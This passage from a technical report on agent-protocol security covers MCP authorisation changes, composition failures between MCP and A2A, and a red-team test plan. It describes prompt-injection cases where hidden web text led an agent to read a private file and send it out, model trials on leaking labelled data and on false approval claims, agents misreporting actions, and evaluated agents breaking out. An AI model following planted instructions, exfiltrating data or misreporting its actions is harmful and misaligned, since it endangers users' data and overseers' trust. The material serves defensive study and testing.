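The researchers confirmed three of the weaknesses, including these two, with separate formal models. They did not reproduce any of the eleven on running agents, so the study shows what A2A's written rules permit but doesn't measure how many products are exposed. They reported the context and identity weaknesses to A2A's maintainers. The project's technical steering committee has replied and is working with the researchers on changes to the specification.

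### Faulty code and optional protections

In November 2025, Louck and colleagues tested running software and compared three protocols against a list of fourteen weaknesses, including long-lived tokens, broad scopes and altered messages. The first was CORAL, in which agents exchange messages through a central server and can pay one another over a blockchain. The second was the Agent Communication Protocol, which has since merged into A2A. The third was A2A, which they judged only from published literature, much of it their own earlier paper.

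The 50 CORAL trials used the project's official server. Another 50 trials, for the Agent Communication Protocol, used a purpose-built simulation of a holiday-booking service.

| Test | CORAL's official server | Agent Communication Protocol simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a participant | Succeeded in every trial with a wrong key or an invented agent name | Succeeded in several trials |
| Altering or replaying a message | Server rejected every attempt | Succeeded |
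| Reading private data | No leak between separate sessions | Invented passport numbers leaked |
| Opening many sessions at once | 20 sessions and 20 connections without any limit | Not tested; judged vulnerable from literature |

CORAL's design includes a secret key for each session, but the server did not check it when a client connected to the message stream, so anyone who knew the session's identifier could listen. This limits the good result for private data, because an agent that could not see another session's messages from its own session could have connected directly to the other session, even with a wrong key.

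Message signatures are optional in the Agent Communication Protocol, and the researchers deliberately set their simulation to check them only partly. Altered messages got through, which is unsurprising with that setting. The result doesn't show how common partial checking is in real deployments, and the researchers describe it as frequent but give no figures.

CORAL's developers have to repair the server and add a test that tries a wrong key. A company that uses a protocol with optional signatures has to turn them on and reject unsigned messages. Before connecting to the verification firm, the insurer could ask to see a test in which the firm's agent rejects a bad credential and a list of the optional protections the firm has enabled.

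The A2A results are the weakest part of the comparison because Louck and colleagues rated A2A vulnerable in all twelve categories that applied to it without running any A2A software, and their analysis predates version 1.0. Their criticism of broad permissions agrees with the later work on delegation, but their ratings do not show that A2A is less secure than CORAL.

### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

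The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, did not require hosts to specify which server a token was for until its June 2025 revision. According to the changelog, this requirement was added to stop hostile servers from obtaining tokens for other services. Later revisions addressed excessive permissions and hosts that use many login systems.

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
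|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Classes MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens that a separate authorisation server issues; requires hosts to name the server a token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | Lets users approve further scopes when a task needs them; supports more ways of finding the authorisation server |
| 28 July 2026 | Adds a check on which authorisation server sent a login response; prohibits the reuse of a host's registration at another authorisation server; removes sessions |

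The November entry comes from that revision's changelog, also from Model Context Protocol.

The new check in July 2026 guards against a mix-up attack. A host may deal with the insurer's authorisation server and a dozen others, one of which an attacker controls. The attacker tries to make the host send that server a login code issued by the insurer's server. To prevent this, the authorisation server includes its identifier in the response, and the host checks that this matches the one it expected before using the code. According to the release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), such attacks are more common in MCP because one client often connects to many servers.

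The fix is still partial. According to the final Model Context Protocol changelog, authorisation servers should send the identifier and hosts must check it if it is present, so a host may still accept a response without one. The project expects a future version to require hosts to reject such responses.

The revision also changes how a host identifies itself to an authorisation server it has never used. Under the older method, dynamic registration, the host registers automatically and the server issues it an identity. MCP's preferred method is now for the host to publish a description of itself at a web address, where the authorisation server can fetch it. The older method will continue to work for at least twelve months. Credentials from an authorisation server are valid only with that server, so the host must store each server's credentials separately and register again if a service moves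 to a different authorisation server.

Approval requests are also easier to trace, because a server may now ask the user for information or confirmation only while it is handling a request from the host. Earlier versions only recommended this restriction. Employees should therefore no longer receive requests unrelated to what the assistant is doing, although a hostile server could still ask a misleading question during a call.

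#### The work that moved to developers

The July revision removed MCP's session identifier, so any copy of a server can process any request. If a server needs to keep information between calls, its developer now has it return an identifier, called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. According to the release post, this works better because the handle is visible to the model, which can use it with different tools.

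Anything else that reads the context can see the handle, and it may end up in logs or in a message to another agent. Suppose the insurer's server gives the model a handle for a half-finished change of address. If the server accepts that handle from anyone, another employee's assistant could complete or alter the change. The developer should tie the handle to the employee's login and check both on every call. A2A's context identifiers need the same protection.

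Confirmation requests create a similar task. When a server asks the employee to approve a change, it can send the host a block of data describing the unfinished work, which the host returns with the answer. The server then doesn't have to store anything. A developer who relies on the block has to make sure nobody has altered it in transit, for example by signing it. Otherwise, the employee might approve one change while the server carries out another.

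The project removed the feature that let hosts ask a server to list its long-running tasks, because without sessions the server had no reliable way to limit the list to the right user's tasks. A developer who builds a similar list now has to filter it by the identity in the access token.

MCP also deprecated "roots", a feature that let a host tell a server which folders to work in. Developers should now supply the folders through the tool's inputs or the server's settings. The settings are the better choice for a security boundary, because the model fills in the tool's inputs and may name the wrong folder after reading malicious text.

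### When old and new servers run together

Many organisations will run both versions for some time. The July specification from Model Context Protocol (2026) allows one server to support both older hosts, which begin with a handshake, and newer ones, which put their version in every request. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said the company was still rolling out support across Claude products.

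Installing the new software does not necessarily switch a system to the new protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the TypeScript development kit, lists three settings for a host.

| Setting | What the host does |
|---|---|
| Legacy, the default | Uses the older protocol without checking for the new one |
| Automatic | Tries the new protocol and falls back if the server supports only the old one |
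| Pinned to July 2026 | Refuses to connect to an older server |

A beta guide from Model Context Protocol warns that a local (stdio) server set up in the old way keeps using the 2025 protocol even after a developer upgrades the software development kit. To switch protocols, the developer has to change how the server starts, and can then choose to refuse older hosts.

A version mistake can also go unnoticed on a server that accepts both the old and new versions. The database company pgEdge describes a request that gives the new version in its HTTP header but omits it from the message. Its server applies the new rules to such a request, because otherwise it would apply the old ones without warning. Other developers may not have considered this case.

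With the automatic setting, the server's reply determines which protocol the host uses, so a hostile server can trigger a fallback by reporting that it supports only the old one. The host's code determines whether it still performs the newer login checks after falling back. The insurer can pin the July version for the customer database, which it controls, and allow the older protocol only for named outside servers that have not yet upgraded. Its threat model should record the version each connection actually uses, which may differ from the version of the installed kit.

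## Why combining protocols adds risks that none has alone

An organisation can secure every connection separately and still miss a leak that runs across two of them. *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), from the security company Snyk, describes a test in which a chat agent running GPT-4o-mini had access to two MCP servers. One fetched web pages, and the other converted files and web pages into Markdown. The researchers asked the agent to fetch a page that contained hidden instructions, and the agent followed them. It read a private file on the machine with the converter, then sent the contents to an outside address through the web-fetching server.

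Every message in this test was valid under MCP, and the web-fetching server worked as intended. The converter did not limit which files it would open, which is an ordinary bug. Snyk reported the bug in May 2025 and supplied a fix, which the maintainer accepted. But the same attack could work without any bug if the converter were replaced by a server that is meant to read a user's documents.

A composition failure is a breach that occurs only when a system connects two servers or protocols. The Snyk case is partly a composition failure, because a flaw in one server made the leak possible and the connection to another server completed it. An agent that uses several protocols combines more kinds of connection, and some researchers argue that this creates risks of its own.

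### The argument from diversity

The argument has four premises:

1. Protocols differ in how they establish identity, obtain consent and limit authority.
2. One context joins them, because the model reads text from every connection together.
3. Each protocol's controls stop at its own edge.
4. Nobody has the job of securing the bridge, which is the host, relay or other software that carries information from one protocol or server to another.

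If all four are true, separate tests of each protocol will miss some failures, and an organisation has to test the joins as well.

The protocols often differ in which controls they lack. In their March 2026 analysis, Zheng and Zhang found that MCP recommended user consent, A2A did not specify it, and the Agent Client Protocol made permission for tool use optional. A2A lets agents delegate tasks, while MCP has no model of delegation. In the later AgentThread analysis, Zheng and colleagues found that all five protocols failed checks on consent, audit records, credentials and safe defaults. Two protocols can therefore fail together because both lack a control or because their controls differ.

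A typical host has a single context. A catalogue of MCP vulnerabilities by sammorrowdrums notes that the tool descriptions of all connected servers end up in one context window, so a hostile server can influence how the model uses a trusted one. Even if the servers cannot read each other's data, the model can carry text from one to the other. Whoever builds the host has some choice in this, and the catalogue recommends running untrusted servers in separate agent sessions. A remote A2A agent also has its own context, so only messages and artifacts pass between the insurer's assistant and the verification firm's agent.

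A protocol's own controls don't apply outside that protocol. For example, the insurer's database checks the host's access token before it releases a customer record. Once the record is in the context, the token has no further effect, and the model can copy the record into an A2A message. A control in the host can cover both protocols. The filter that removes everything except the name and address works whichever protocol supplied the record.

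Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host should enforce the boundaries between servers, and MCP's security guidance covers proxy servers that connect hosts to outside services, so it is too strong to say that nobody is responsible for the bridge. But hosts enforce these boundaries unevenly. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compared seven applications that use MCP, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while Cursor was highly susceptible to attacks in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another. Zheng and colleagues found that neither specification made anyone responsible for a bridge between MCP and A2A.

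Even with these corrections, the points where protocols meet are worth testing. A host may be required to keep its connections separate, but testing a single connection cannot show whether it does.

#### How many pairings there are

With n protocols, the number of possible pairings, including a protocol with itself, is

n(n + 1) / 2

Five protocols therefore give 5 × 6 / 2 = 15 pairings. Ten of these combine different protocols, and five combine a protocol with itself, as in the Snyk case. A sixth protocol would add six more pairings.

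The number of pairings does not measure risk. The insurer uses only MCP and A2A, which gives three pairings. If its host connects to ten MCP servers, those servers form 45 pairs, all within the pairing of MCP with MCP. Most of them may be harmless. Two servers that supply public weather data and exchange rates have little to leak, whereas one pair that can read customer records and send email could cause a serious breach. A pairing adds no risk if no software carries information between its two sides.

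### How AgentThread searches for composition failures

Zheng and Zhang's *AgentRFC* included an early attempt to find such failures by formal analysis. They built five joined models and checked 21 security rules, of which 20 failed. AgentThread, which they published with three colleagues in June 2026, covers more pairings and includes more tests on real software.

The team extracts the clauses that affect security from a protocol's published documents, 37 for MCP. For each clause, they record who has to act and whether the rule is compulsory, recommended, optional or absent. A program turns these records into a formal model of the states a system can be in and the steps that can change them. If a clause has more than one reasonable reading, the model allows each of them.

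A program called a model checker searches this model for a forbidden state, such as one in which an agent has more authority than it received. Any sequence of steps that reaches a forbidden state is a counterexample to the security rule, and the team then tries to replay those steps on real software.

The team applied 11 checks to each of the five protocols individually and reported 35 findings. Ten checks passed and ten did not apply. Three of the findings concern missing rules about combining the protocol with others. According to the main results, tests on software confirmed 12 findings. The true number may be higher, because the paper's summary of those tests also lists confirmed failures for ANP and the Agent Client Protocol that the main results omit.

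To study a pairing, the team joins two formal models and adds the steps by which a bridge carries information between them. They also list what the bridge may read, write and use, then check obligations, which are security rules that should still hold after the join. Of the 43 obligations, 31 concern possible attack paths and 12 whether the bridge stays within its own permissions. The model checker found counterexamples to 30 of the 43.

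| Pairing | Obligations that failed | Example of a failure | Tests of the joined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 7 of 9 | Tool output leads to wider authority for another agent | Model only |
| MCP and MCP | 5 of 7 | Hostile text passes along a chain of servers | Ran on real software |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 3 of 4 | An action avoids the user's approval | Model only |
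| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 3 of 5 | The two protocols represent authority differently | Model only |
| A2A and A2A | 2 of 4 | Authority grows when two groups of agents connect | Model only |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 4 of 6 | Text from a tool leads to an action on the developer's machine | Mostly code inspection, with one test on running software |
| ANP and MCP | 3 of 4 | A verified sender delivers hostile text | Model only |
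| ANP and A2A | 3 of 4 | A verified agent passes on too much authority | Model only |

#### From an MCP tool to an A2A agent

The pairing of MCP and A2A is the closest to the insurer's system. Applied to the address check, the counterexample would run as follows:

1. A customer's note containing instructions reaches the insurer's host through MCP, and nothing removes the instructions.
2. The host uses the text to prepare a task for the verification firm's agent. In the formal model, the bridge is now tainted.
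3. The tainted bridge causes the firm's agent to receive more authority than its original grant allowed, which breaks the rule that delegated rights must shrink or stay the same.
4. Neither protocol's records explain the whole sequence, because the bridge lies outside both.

This sequence exploits a weakness that already existed in each protocol, unfiltered tool output in MCP and unlimited delegation in A2A. Joining the protocols changes who can exploit the A2A weakness. Without the bridge, an attacker would need some influence over an agent that delegates tasks, but the bridge might let a customer who can only fill in a form affect the delegation.

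The formal model contains no language model. It treats the bridge as either tainted or clean, and assumes that a tainted bridge can widen an agent's authority. The counterexample therefore shows that the written rules allow this path, but not how often a real assistant would follow it.

#### Three kinds of failure that recur

Zheng and colleagues group the failures in the other seven pairings into three kinds. Hidden intermediaries cause some of them. If the insurer connects to an MCP server that forwards calls to another company's server, the host may not know the other server exists, in which case it cannot check that server's identity or work out where a hostile sentence came from. A credential meant for the server the insurer approved may also travel further along the chain.

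Other risks come from mismatched rules on consent or authority. An action may need the user's approval in one protocol but not in another, and the bridge between them has to apply one of the two rules. If its developer never considered the difference, the bridge does this without notifying anyone.

Failures also occur when a host treats a verified identity as evidence that a message is safe or that a delegation stays within its limits, as in both pairings with ANP.

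#### What the counterexamples leave open

About 70% of the obligations failed, but that share depends on which obligations the researchers chose and does not estimate how many real systems are vulnerable. The equivalent figure in AgentRFC was 95%. The later list includes checks on whether the bridge exceeds its own permissions, which may explain some of the difference.

The models are also small, with only a few agents, sessions or messages. That is enough to demonstrate a failure, but an obligation that passes might still fail in a larger system or after more than the twelve operations that the search allows. The study covers eight of the fifteen possible pairs of protocols. It does not cover combinations of three, such as a coding agent that runs in an editor, uses MCP tools and delegates work through A2A, because those models would take much longer to search and would make it harder to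 tell which bridge caused a failure.

Only nine of the team's 80 tests concerned combinations of protocols. Four used a chain of MCP servers, four inspected code that combines MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, and one confirmed an injection in a running version of that combination. The software included the development kits for MCP (version 1.26.0) and the Agent Client Protocol (version 0.9.0). MCP has since removed sessions, so any failure that depends on a session needs retesting.

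### How models handle data that crosses from MCP to A2A

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, August 2026) tested what real models do with a record at such a join. The model received a synthetic customer record from a local MCP server and could either send a message to a remote A2A agent or stop. The record contained a name, email address, phone number, account number, internal note and credential. The host's policy prohibited sending confidential, internal or sensitive content unless the user or the task explicitly authorised it.

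Mahapatra wrote ten records and made three versions of each, keeping the values the same. One version was labelled confidential and internal at the top, one was labelled public and shareable at the top, and one had no label. Mahapatra gave every version to each of four models four times, for a total of 480 trials. A trial counted as copying if the outgoing message contained at least one of the six values exactly as written.

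| Model | Confidential label | No label | Public label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

The public label made Claude Sonnet 5 copy values much more often, with increases for all ten records. The label mainly affected whether the model sent a message, since every message it sent contained at least one of the values. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna sent a message in at least 36 of the 40 trials under each label, but copied values only when the record was marked public.

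GPT-5.6 Terra sent messages in about half of the trials or more and never copied a value exactly. It may still have revealed information by paraphrasing, which the test did not detect. The effect of the confidential label is also unclear, because three of the models copied nothing even without it, so the label could not have reduced their rates.

The four repeats of each record are not independent, so 37 of 40 is less precise than it looks. The study also did not include a test with a single protocol, and Claude Sonnet 5 might have copied the same values into an email sent through an MCP tool. The study therefore shows that a label can affect what crosses from MCP to A2A, but not that using two protocols caused the copying.

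#### Whether the copying was a failure

An assistant that sends a record labelled public to the verification firm is doing what the label permits, provided the insurer's data owner has approved the record for release. Refusing to send it would make the assistant less useful without protecting anything.

The records in the study were labelled public but contained internal notes and credentials, which a company would rarely want to release. A careful employee who saw a credential there might question the label. Claude Sonnet 5 copied values from these records in most trials, though it never copied the credential. Whether copying those values counts as a failure depends on whether the model should follow the label or check it against the contents.

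It also depends on who can set the label. In the study, the label was the first line of the record's text. If the insurer's system worked this way, a customer who could edit that text could change how the assistant treated the whole record. The insurer should keep the label in a separate field that only the data owner can change. The host's code can then enforce the label before any data leaves, without relying on the model to interpret it.

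#### Claims of prior approval

In an earlier experiment with the same four models, Mahapatra tested false approvals. The remote A2A agent returned an artifact in which it claimed that someone had already approved an action and that the model should carry it out immediately. In a matched control, the agent reported in the artifact that approval was still pending.

In the 319 usable trials, 159 of which contained the false claim, no model requested an action that would change anything. This is not good evidence that the models can resist such claims. Mahapatra suggests that the task may have given them too little reason to request a change, and says a further test needs a case in which they do request one.

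The false claim of approval did make one model, Claude Sonnet 5, less likely to stop. It stopped in 95% of the control trials but in only 25% of those with the false claim, often making a read-only diagnostic call instead. A read-only call can still reveal data, depending on where its result goes next.

### Whether diversity or joining causes the problem

Using only one protocol would not prevent composition failures. The Snyk case involved only MCP, and AgentThread found counterexamples to five of the seven obligations for MCP joined with itself. Such a failure may occur even with a single server. The sammorrowdrums catalogue describes an attack, reported by Invariant Labs in May 2025, in which hostile text in a public GitHub repository could lead an agent to leak data from private repositories. GitHub's MCP server gave the agent access to both.

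In AgentThread's totals, pairings of different protocols failed 23 of 32 obligations (72%), and pairings of a protocol with itself failed 7 of 11 (64%). Each pairing had its own list of obligations, so this small difference is not a reliable measure of how much using different protocols adds to the failure rate.

The tools' capabilities may matter more than the protocols that connect them. Snyk's *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem* recommends looking for sequences in which an agent reads untrusted text, obtains sensitive data and then sends something to a public destination. Snyk sells security products for this purpose, but its advice fits the company's own test and would apply equally if the file converter used A2A or a private connector.

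Shared protocols can also reduce risk. If ten applications and a hundred tools all support the same standard, the organisation has 110 components to maintain instead of up to a thousand separate integrations. Maintainers of a shared project can also coordinate repairs. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, maintainers who receive a report about one development kit check whether other official kits have the same flaw, so they can release the fixes together. But a weakness in a shared kit can reach every product built with it.

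The case against using several protocols is strongest where two of them have different rules for the same action. Suppose the insurer's host requires an employee's approval for any MCP tool call that sends customer data outside the company. The model could send the same data to the verification firm in an A2A message, and A2A does not specify a consent step. Unless the host's developers have added one, the data leaves without the employee's approval. Zheng and Zhang call this a confused deputy problem, with the bridge as the deputy.

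Passing authority between protocols is similarly difficult. An MCP access token may allow the host to read customer records, while the A2A task should concern only one customer's address. The host has to turn the wider permission into a narrower request, and neither protocol defines how. With two MCP servers, the host can at least apply the same approval rule to every tool call and use one access token format.

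Combining protocols therefore adds a kind of failure that a single protocol does not have. To find out how much risk this adds, researchers would need to run the same task with the same tools and permissions, first through one protocol and then through two. Neither AgentThread nor Mahapatra's study makes that comparison.

### Who has to fix a composition failure

When a bug is in one server, it is clear who should fix it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports a researcher's account of five organisations that each repaired their own MCP servers. The flaw was server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, possibly to a private network. Each organisation could fix it without waiting for the others.

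Composition failures are harder to report and repair. Zheng and colleagues note that security programmes expect a reproducible demonstration and a clear remedy, but each step in a composition failure may look normal to the company responsible for that step. In the Snyk case, the maintainer of the web-fetching server could reasonably say that the server was supposed to fetch pages. The host's developer could say that the user had chosen to install both servers.

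The study also examined who was responsible for the security controls in four of the protocols, excluding the Agent Communication Protocol, and found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification assigned responsibility for a control but the development kit provided no way to enforce it. ANP's identity check was the only control with both an assigned owner and working enforcement.

#### The dispute over MCP's local connections

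A 2026 dispute between OX Security and Anthropic shows how disagreement about ownership can delay a repair. It concerned stdio, MCP's connection for local servers. The host starts such a server by running a command from its configuration, so if an attacker can change that configuration, the host may run the attacker's command instead.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design flaw in Anthropic's official development kits. The company says it ran commands on six live platforms and found more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers, with up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in total. It had an interest in the outcome, since it released protections for its own customers after the research, but its findings led to fixes in several products, including LiteLLM and DocsGPT.

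Some of the attacks crossed from one component to another. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, describes how text on a hostile website could lead an AI coding assistant to propose a change to the editor's MCP configuration. The Windsurf editor accepted the change without the developer's approval and ran the command it contained, using the MCP software to start the program.

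OX reported the problem to Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic replied, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain said that application developers should check untrusted input, and Cursor said that its users had to approve configuration changes. flyingpenguin sides with OX and promotes a competing product, but the replies are useful evidence of how each company divides responsibility.

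The maintainers' position has a sound technical basis. Starting a local server means running its code, so a user who installs a hostile server has already let it act. Model Context Protocol's policy states that the stdio connection is not a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach), so organisations that want those limits have to enforce them separately. According to bdtechtalks, the maintainers also argue that a universal standard should not restrict which programs developers may run.

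That argument is less convincing when the user did not choose the command. If an editor lets a web page change its configuration, the user no longer makes the decision on which the design relies. OX also showed that developers can find it difficult to protect themselves. Flowise, a tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands, but OX got around the restriction.

The same result weakens one of OX's proposed remedies. OX says Anthropic could protect all downstream products by adding a list of permitted commands to the official kits. If attackers could get around Flowise's list, they might also get around Anthropic's. Another proposal, to run only commands that a server has declared in advance in a manifest, would give attackers fewer ways to manipulate commands. But it would limit developers who need to build commands at runtime, and someone would still have to check the manifests.

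SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says it is fair to hold developers responsible for what they build. It notes that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX's tests, so effective checks are possible. But it cites the number of successful attacks as evidence that many developers do not add such checks. A safer default in the shared development kits would help those developers most.

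Tom's Hardware points out that the Agentic AI Foundation had already taken over MCP by then, so Anthropic was no longer the only party that could make such a change. A proposal from Model Context Protocol would place part of the duty on hosts by requiring any host that offers one-click installation of local servers to apply security controls before it runs a command. This would address how a hostile configuration enters the host and still let developers choose their own programs.

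#### What falls to the organisation running the host

In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that MCP's July 2026 revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the services they run. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a similar assessment by Akamai, which sells security services. Akamai also says that the revision removes some older weaknesses, so the change does not make MCP less secure overall.

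Downstream repairs can take a long time. In November 2026, Matthews reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. The five flaws it had made public had fixes, but many of the flaws it had reported privately still had none. The insurer could be running a vulnerable server without any public warning.

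Whoever can stop a composition failure should therefore be responsible for fixing it. The file converter's maintainer has to limit which files it opens, and the maintainers of a shared kit can provide safer defaults. Only the host's operator can see that an agent has read untrusted text through one connection and is about to send private data through another. At the insurer, the host team should own the rule for such cases and have the authority to block a combination of tools even when each tool has passed its own review.

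The insurer does not control the verification firm's system. If the firm's agent combines the customer's address with text from a hostile website, the insurer's host may receive only the finished artifact. The firm has to secure its agent's connection to the website, and the contract should name who at each company will investigate when neither side finds a fault in its own software.

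## What a red-team test plan should cover

A threat model lists what could go wrong with the insurer's assistant. In red-teaming, testers attack the system with its owner's permission, much as a determined adversary would, to learn whether the controls stop the attack and whether anyone notices it.

THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Issues Recommendations on Using AI for 'Offensive Security'* (2024) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, distinguishes red-teaming from two narrower tests, vulnerability assessment and penetration testing. In a vulnerability assessment, automated scanners look for weaknesses. In a penetration test, testers also exploit the weaknesses they find. A red team simulates a longer, multi-stage attack, often to test detection and response. A scanner might find that the insurer's MCP server uses a library with a catalogued flaw, but it would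 not show whether the assistant follows instructions in a customer's note.

Conformance testing checks whether software follows a protocol's specification. Zheng and Zhang's AgentRFC includes a tool for this, AgentConform, as Mahapatra notes. Software can pass this test and still be unsafe. Lotfi and colleagues confirmed eleven weaknesses in A2A, all of which remained when every participant obeyed every rule.

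It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources. An MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client, as PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out, so testers can examine much of it without a model. For example, they can check whether a tool that the server hides from some users still runs when one of those users calls it. Fixing such flaws early lets the red team concentrate on attacks that need the whole system.

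### Which guidance is current

The most detailed public guide is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, released on 28 May 2025 and still the current edition. Its lead author, Huang (2025), also proposed MAESTRO. The guide sets out tests for twelve categories of threat, from hijacked permissions to untraceable actions. It includes MCP and A2A servers in the attack surface but organises its tests by threat, so a team has to work out which connection each test applies to. It doesn't cover threat modelling, risk ranking or detailed fixes.

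In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a report on an open-source Microsoft tool that sends hostile prompts to a model and scores the replies. A companion article, *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), explains what the tool cannot observe.

OWASP has several overlapping publications on AI testing. OWASP (2025) announced its GenAI Red Teaming Guide in January 2025, and OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* now lists version 1.0 of a newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual. The manual divides the work into eight phases, from planning to repair, according to NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to it. It was still open for public comment in July 2026, so details may change. OWASP (2026) also published a taxonomy of agentic red-teaming in March 2026, and OWASP's *AI security testing* has a section on agents. ReversingLabs reports that a separate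 AI Testing Guide contains 32 standardised test cases, but OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project.

Government work so far consists mainly of experiments. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes new attacks on agents that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute developed together. A year later, CAISI published a Federal Register notice (2026) asking the public for evidence on agent security. The answers may inform technical guidelines.

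### What to test and what to record

The table applies rules from this guidance, and from research where the guidance is thin, to the kinds of connection the insurer uses.

| Area | Rule that must hold | Evidence to collect | Published source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Text from one server does not change how the agent uses another server's tools | The tool list the model received and every call it then made | Huang |
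| Tool responses | Instructions in returned data do not give the agent a new task | The user's request, the returned text and all later calls | NIST; Huang |
| Messages from other agents | The agent verifies the sender and checks the content before changing its plan or memory | The sender's verified identity, the message, and the plan before and after | Huang |
| Credentials | Access covers only the current task and ends with it; a session identifier does not count as proof of identity | Permissions before, during and after the task; the server's replies to forbidden requests | Huang; PortSwigger |
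| Updates | An altered tool or library does not enter use unnoticed | The version actually running, alerts from integrity checks, and test results before and after | Huang; Cloud Security Alliance |
| Join: MCP server to MCP server | Data reaches a second server only where policy allows | Marked test values, traced from one server to the other | Mahapatra |
| Join: MCP tool to A2A agent | The outgoing task contains no forbidden data and no added authority | The tool's result and the outgoing message, in one ordered log | Mahapatra; Zheng and colleagues |
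| Join: A2A agent to MCP tool | A returned artifact does not trigger an unapproved call, even if it claims approval | The artifact, the host's own approval record and any attempted call | Huang; Mahapatra |
| Join: A2A agent to A2A agent | Rights shrink or stay the same at each step, and every action leads back to the original requester | The rights granted at each step and the logs of every company involved | Huang; Zheng and colleagues |

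An organisation that also uses ANP or the Agent Client Protocol needs a row for each additional join. AgentThread's lists of obligations are a starting point.

Most of the evidence comes from records of the agent's actions, because a model's reply can be misleading. An assistant may write that it has disabled a firewall without calling any tool, or make a forbidden call and never mention it. PyRIT scores only the reply. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore advises teams to log the tool calls and compare them with what the model wrote.

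How hostile text reaches the model also matters. The Alliance's example prompts for PyRIT, like many in Huang's guide, are direct requests for something forbidden, such as administrator rights. They are a reasonable test of how the model responds to a hostile employee, but a model that refuses them may still follow hostile instructions in a customer's note.

Testing the joins will take the most work. Huang describes tracing an agent's action through the tools it triggers as the most complex part of agent red-teaming, because no general method covers every kind of tool. At the insurer, part of that trace is in the verification firm's logs, so the two companies have to agree before the test on what the firm will share.

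### Rules for running the tests

OWASP's testing steps begin with objectives and scope. The insurer can take its scenarios from its threat model, but it can authorise attacks only on systems it owns. The verification firm has to agree in writing before anyone attacks its agent, and the model supplier's and cloud provider's terms may also restrict testing.

The insurer could avoid some of this by building a stand-in for the firm's agent. Mahapatra did so for both protocols, with a local MCP server on version 2.0.0 of the Python kit and a local agent that used A2A 1.0.0 message formats. Only the models were real. A stand-in makes a test safe and repeatable, but it can't reveal mistakes in the firm's own software.

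Huang's guide recommends that testers prepare a protected environment. For the insurer, this means invented customer records, credentials that work nowhere else and no route to the open internet. When CAISI tested whether an agent would download and run a hostile program, it gave the agent a container (an isolated software environment) instead of a user's computer. Testers should check the isolation separately before the test starts, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being evaluated at the time.

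Under the OWASP manual, teams set rules of engagement during planning. These should specify who can halt the test and which events end it immediately, such as a real customer's data appearing in a log or traffic reaching an address outside the test network. The plan should also set the number of trials in advance. If testers keep adding trials until an attack works, or stop once the results look good, the attack success rate they report will be biased. Mahapatra set the scenarios, scoring rule and number of trials before running the main study.

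The plan should also set out in advance how failures will be disclosed, because a failure at a join between protocols may concern the insurer, the verification firm and the maintainers of a development kit. A complete log of the sequence lets them reproduce the failure. The insurer and the firm should agree how long to keep the details private while they work on a repair.

Every test result should record the versions of the model, host, servers and development kits, and the protocol version that the two sides actually used. OWASP's steps end with a retest after repairs. According to NeuralTrust, the manual goes further by turning each successful attack into a regression test that runs automatically when the software changes, and pairing that test with a way to detect the attack in operation. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests running tests after a change to the model, the prompt, the application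 or its filters.

A new specification for any of the system's protocols is another reason to retest. Passing a test of MCP's session handling in early 2026 gives no assurance about the handles that replaced sessions in July. Regression tests also cannot replace new attempts by human testers, because a repair that blocks an old attack may not block the same attack in new wording.

### What the public test suites leave out

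A benchmark is a shared set of tests that lets teams compare results. Most benchmarks for agent protocols cover one protocol each. The table is based on Mahapatra's descriptions.

| Test suite | What it covers | Joins it tests |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Security Bench | 12 types of attack on the stages of tool use, with 405 tools and 2,000 attack cases | None between protocols |
| MCP-SafetyBench | 20 types of attack on the server, host and user sides, in tasks of several steps on real MCP servers | None between protocols |
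| MCPSecBench | 17 types of attack on four parts of MCP's attack surface | None between protocols |
| MCPHunt | Data that spreads between servers while an agent uses several of them | MCP server to MCP server |
| A2ASecBench | Six attacks at different stages of an A2A exchange, including supply-chain manipulation and weaknesses in the protocol's logic | None between protocols |

Counts of attack types don't show which MCP suite is broadest, because each team defines its categories differently. One suite may list three attack types that another groups as one.

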